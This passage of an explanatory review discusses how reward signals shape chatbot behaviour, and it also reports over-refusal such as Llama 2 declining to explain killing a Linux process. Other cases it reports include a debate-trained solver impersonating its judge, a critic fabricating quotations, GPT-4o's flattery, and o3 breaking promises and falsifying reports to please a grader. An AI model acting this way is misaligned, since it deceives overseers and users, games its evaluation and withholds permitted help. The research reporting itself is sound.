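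A language model produced the ratings used in training, but the final test used real people. The simulation also had access to the true features of every product. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove right or wrong, and a simulation of its outcome could be mistaken. The paper argues that an assistant can't gain by distorting the simulation, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant said. That removes an incentive to mislead people, but an inaccurate simulation could still reward bad advice.

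In debate training, a critic tells the judge what is wrong with an answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style maths problems. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family both wrote and criticised solutions, and a weaker model acted as judge, voting eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run with verifiable rewards.

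| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy reached |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from this peak. It had learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge. No human rater had taught it to do this, so a chatbot can learn to sound authoritative just from a judge model's weaknesses. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters when developers have no correct answers they can use to decide when to stop training.

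Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. Comparing answers therefore doesn't prevent exploitation if the judge can't check whether they are correct.

Debate has its own form of reward hacking. In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers limited each objection to 50 to 150 words. This kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. The trained critic rarely admitted that a solution was correct and often quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting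 the solver reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Training with debate also takes more steps to reach its best accuracy. Maths problems have definite answers, whereas Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones on questions of value. Even in maths, the critic had difficulty winning by telling the truth. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether or not the solution was correct. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

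## What follows for alignment that relies on reward models?

For at least two large developers, a score fitted to human choices is no longer the whole reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI was then training ChatGPT's models, by fine-tuning on good example answers and then using reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. In choosing these signals, OpenAI considered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. OpenAI did not publish the weight given to each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much users' approval counted.

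The Chinese developer DeepSeek no longer uses a conventional reward model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Rules and test cases check the answers that a program can verify. On other tasks, the model being trained grades answers itself, using rubrics. DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time, and says that this takes very few human annotations. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models for areas such as maths and coding, then teaches a single model to imitate them.

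DeepSeek has replaced the judge, but a rubric usually still produces a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this number depends heavily on how good the checker is. A model that judges its own answers may also miss the mistakes in them. If it wrongly thinks a bridge opened in 1932, it will probably accept that date when judging too.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference models can be opaque and that verifiable rewards cover only some tasks. Some developers therefore combine several kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

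Written specifications can also teach a model directly. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it taught Astra the Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training. It also adjusts scores when testing health advice, because rubrics tend to reward long answers. On one benchmark, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7.

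### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours.

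In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, users' saved memories and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

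A small change in the weights given to reward signals can make training favor flattery, even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. At 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training makes flattery more common.

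OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

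Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when its measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give more weight to hands-on testing.

The diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither account reports removing the changes one at a time to test their effects. The user ratings may therefore not have been the main cause. The episode is also evidence about flattery, which can increase without any change in how confidently a model states facts.

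### When the tests reward the same mistake

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because OpenAI judged it partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had added to the reward. If users like flattery, it will score well on both. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that developers often use human approval both to train a model and to evaluate it, so training and evaluation tend to fail together.

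In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe a more general problem called objective mismatch. Developers measure how well the reward model predicts raters' choices, how much reward the policy earns, and how well the finished chatbot does on evaluations. They tend to assume that improving one improves the others. The term comes from research on agents that learn to predict their surroundings, where the most accurate predictions don't always lead to the best decisions.

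One of their examples is a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. They also list hedging, self-doubt and verbosity among the signs that ChatGPT was trained too hard on an imperfect reward. This behavior, like InstructGPT's excessive hedging, is evidence that a flawed reward can make a chatbot too timid as well as too confident.

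Lambert and Calandra asked for better tests of reward models, and researchers have since built several, including RewardBench and JudgeBiasBench. These tests can reveal a bias in one reward model, but they can't show what happens when a developer combines that model with other signals, or whether users will still be glad of the chatbot's advice a month later.

A reward can also affect behaviour outside the situation it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

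OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but use of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company had also reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which can reinforce a habit. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same habit.

The method that traced the goblins could also help trace overconfidence, though overconfidence is harder to count than mentions of goblins because a model can sound too sure without using any particular word. Developers could take hedged and unhedged answers to the same question, check which were correct, and see which reward signals favoured the unhedged mistakes.

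### Models that act on what the judge wants

A chatbot can pick up a habit that gets high scores from its grader without having any information about the grader. The amplification theorem requires only that some answers score higher than others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for a more deliberate behaviour called reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards.

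This is hard to detect, because a model that follows its developer's wishes and one that follows the grader will do the same thing whenever the two agree. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The measure is:

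grader gap = (how often the first copy writes compact lists) − (how often the second copy does)

If the first copy writes compact lists 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to describe both parties because, in early trials that described only one, models inferred that the others shared its preference, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please.

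They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, how much the model sided with one over the other changed comparatively little.

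Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing its task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

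| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Documents in which the grader wanted the task finished therefore had little effect on its behavior, while those in which the grader wanted honesty had a large one. The results were similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

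These results make it more worrying that models may learn to please a judge. A model that is honest only because it expects a reward for honesty may pass an honesty test, then stop being honest when it infers that nobody is checking. Punishing bad behaviour could teach it what graders want without changing what it does when it isn't graded.

But the grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, so the study does not show that chatbots sound confident to please human raters. It does show that replacing raters with automatic checks may not stop a model from satisfying its grader in ways that go against its developer's interests. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was less clear on two of the four main tests. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that training on the documents could have changed the model in unintended ways.

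In an online discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers said the method could also measure sycophancy, though they had not tried it. It could also test confidence, by giving one copy of a model documents that say raters prefer unhedged answers and users prefer honest hedges, and giving another copy documents that say the opposite.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, published less than two months later, give some reason for optimism about honesty. On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, Astra misreported a quarter as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also a tenth as likely to hide the fact that its search tool was broken. However, a reward-seeking model that recognised these tests would also do well on them,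 and OpenAI says readers should take Astra's awareness of evaluations into account.

### Are preference scores a sound basis for alignment?

Lambert and colleagues give one of the fullest arguments against the assumptions behind RLHF, including that every preference can be measured and that a higher score means better behaviour. They add that, according to some economists, people also have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a user who enjoys flattery but wishes he didn't might still give it a thumbs-up, which would record only his enjoyment.

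On this view, collecting more ratings only measures the wrong thing more precisely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument for aligning AI with the standards of a good assistant supports this view. But ratings can still be evidence of what helps people, even if they don't define it. Lambert and colleagues themselves ask developers to test reward models more rigorously and disclose more about them.

OpenAI's practice reflects a more favourable view that preference scores are useful as one signal among several. The best argument for this view is that different signals can catch different mistakes. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of confident wrong answers. Together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same answers. Casper and colleagues recommend using several safety measures that fail in different ways, but warn that such measures may be hard to find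 because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods.

How developers combine the signals matters as much as how many they use. Two checks give the 4% figure only if either can reject an answer on its own, which a weighted sum doesn't guarantee. OpenAI's decision to let concerns about behaviour block a release is closer to letting either check reject an answer, though it applies to whole models rather than single answers.

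A third view is that the form of the reward matters less than the reliability of the people providing the feedback, which falls as tasks get harder. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries, even with unlimited time. They also describe a robot hand that learned to move into the line of sight between the raters and an object, which the raters mistook for reaching for the object.

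In their survey, Casper and colleagues separate problems that better RLHF could solve from fundamental ones that require a different method or extra safeguards. Overconfidence has causes of both kinds. They consider a link between confidence and correctness in the base model's answers to be a solvable problem, and people's failure to recognise confident mistakes to be a fundamental one.

Since 2023, developers have relied less on raters for some difficult work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can find unknown security flaws. A rater might not follow how it found them, but a program can test whether an attack succeeds. The argument about human judgement therefore applies mainly to hard tasks that no program can check, such as advising on legal strategy. The o3 results complicate the argument further, because the model's output there was geared to an automatic grader.

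### Which results would separate these views?

The three views could each be right about different tasks, but they predict different results from the same experiments.

| Experiment | Preference scores are unsound | They are useful alongside other signals | Human judgement is the weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give raters expert help and plenty of time, but keep one score | Little improvement where the problem is what people value | Some improvement | Large improvement, especially on hard tasks |
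| Keep the same raters, but add independent checks that can reject an answer | Problems remain on questions of value | Improvement on most tasks | Improvement only where the checks don't rely on the same judgement |
| Remove preference scores and keep the other signals | Answers are as good or better | Answers get worse where the other signals are weak | The result depends on who or what judges instead |

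The shopping experiment in *RLHS* comes close to the first of these, because it gave evaluators better information and kept a single rating as the reward. Its results support the view that evaluators' judgement is the weak point, at least when a purchase plainly succeeds or fails. It doesn't test choices that more information might not settle, such as whether an honest letter to an estranged father is better than a kind one.

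DeepSeek has in effect tried the third experiment by removing its scalar reward model, but it changed other parts of its training too. A fair test would train the same model with and without preference scores, with everything else unchanged. Judges who had no part in the training should then assess the answers, and some should do so weeks later, when users know how the advice turned out. Researchers should also report results separately for easy and hard questions, and for questions with and without a known answer. Otherwise a large gain in maths could hide worse personal advice.
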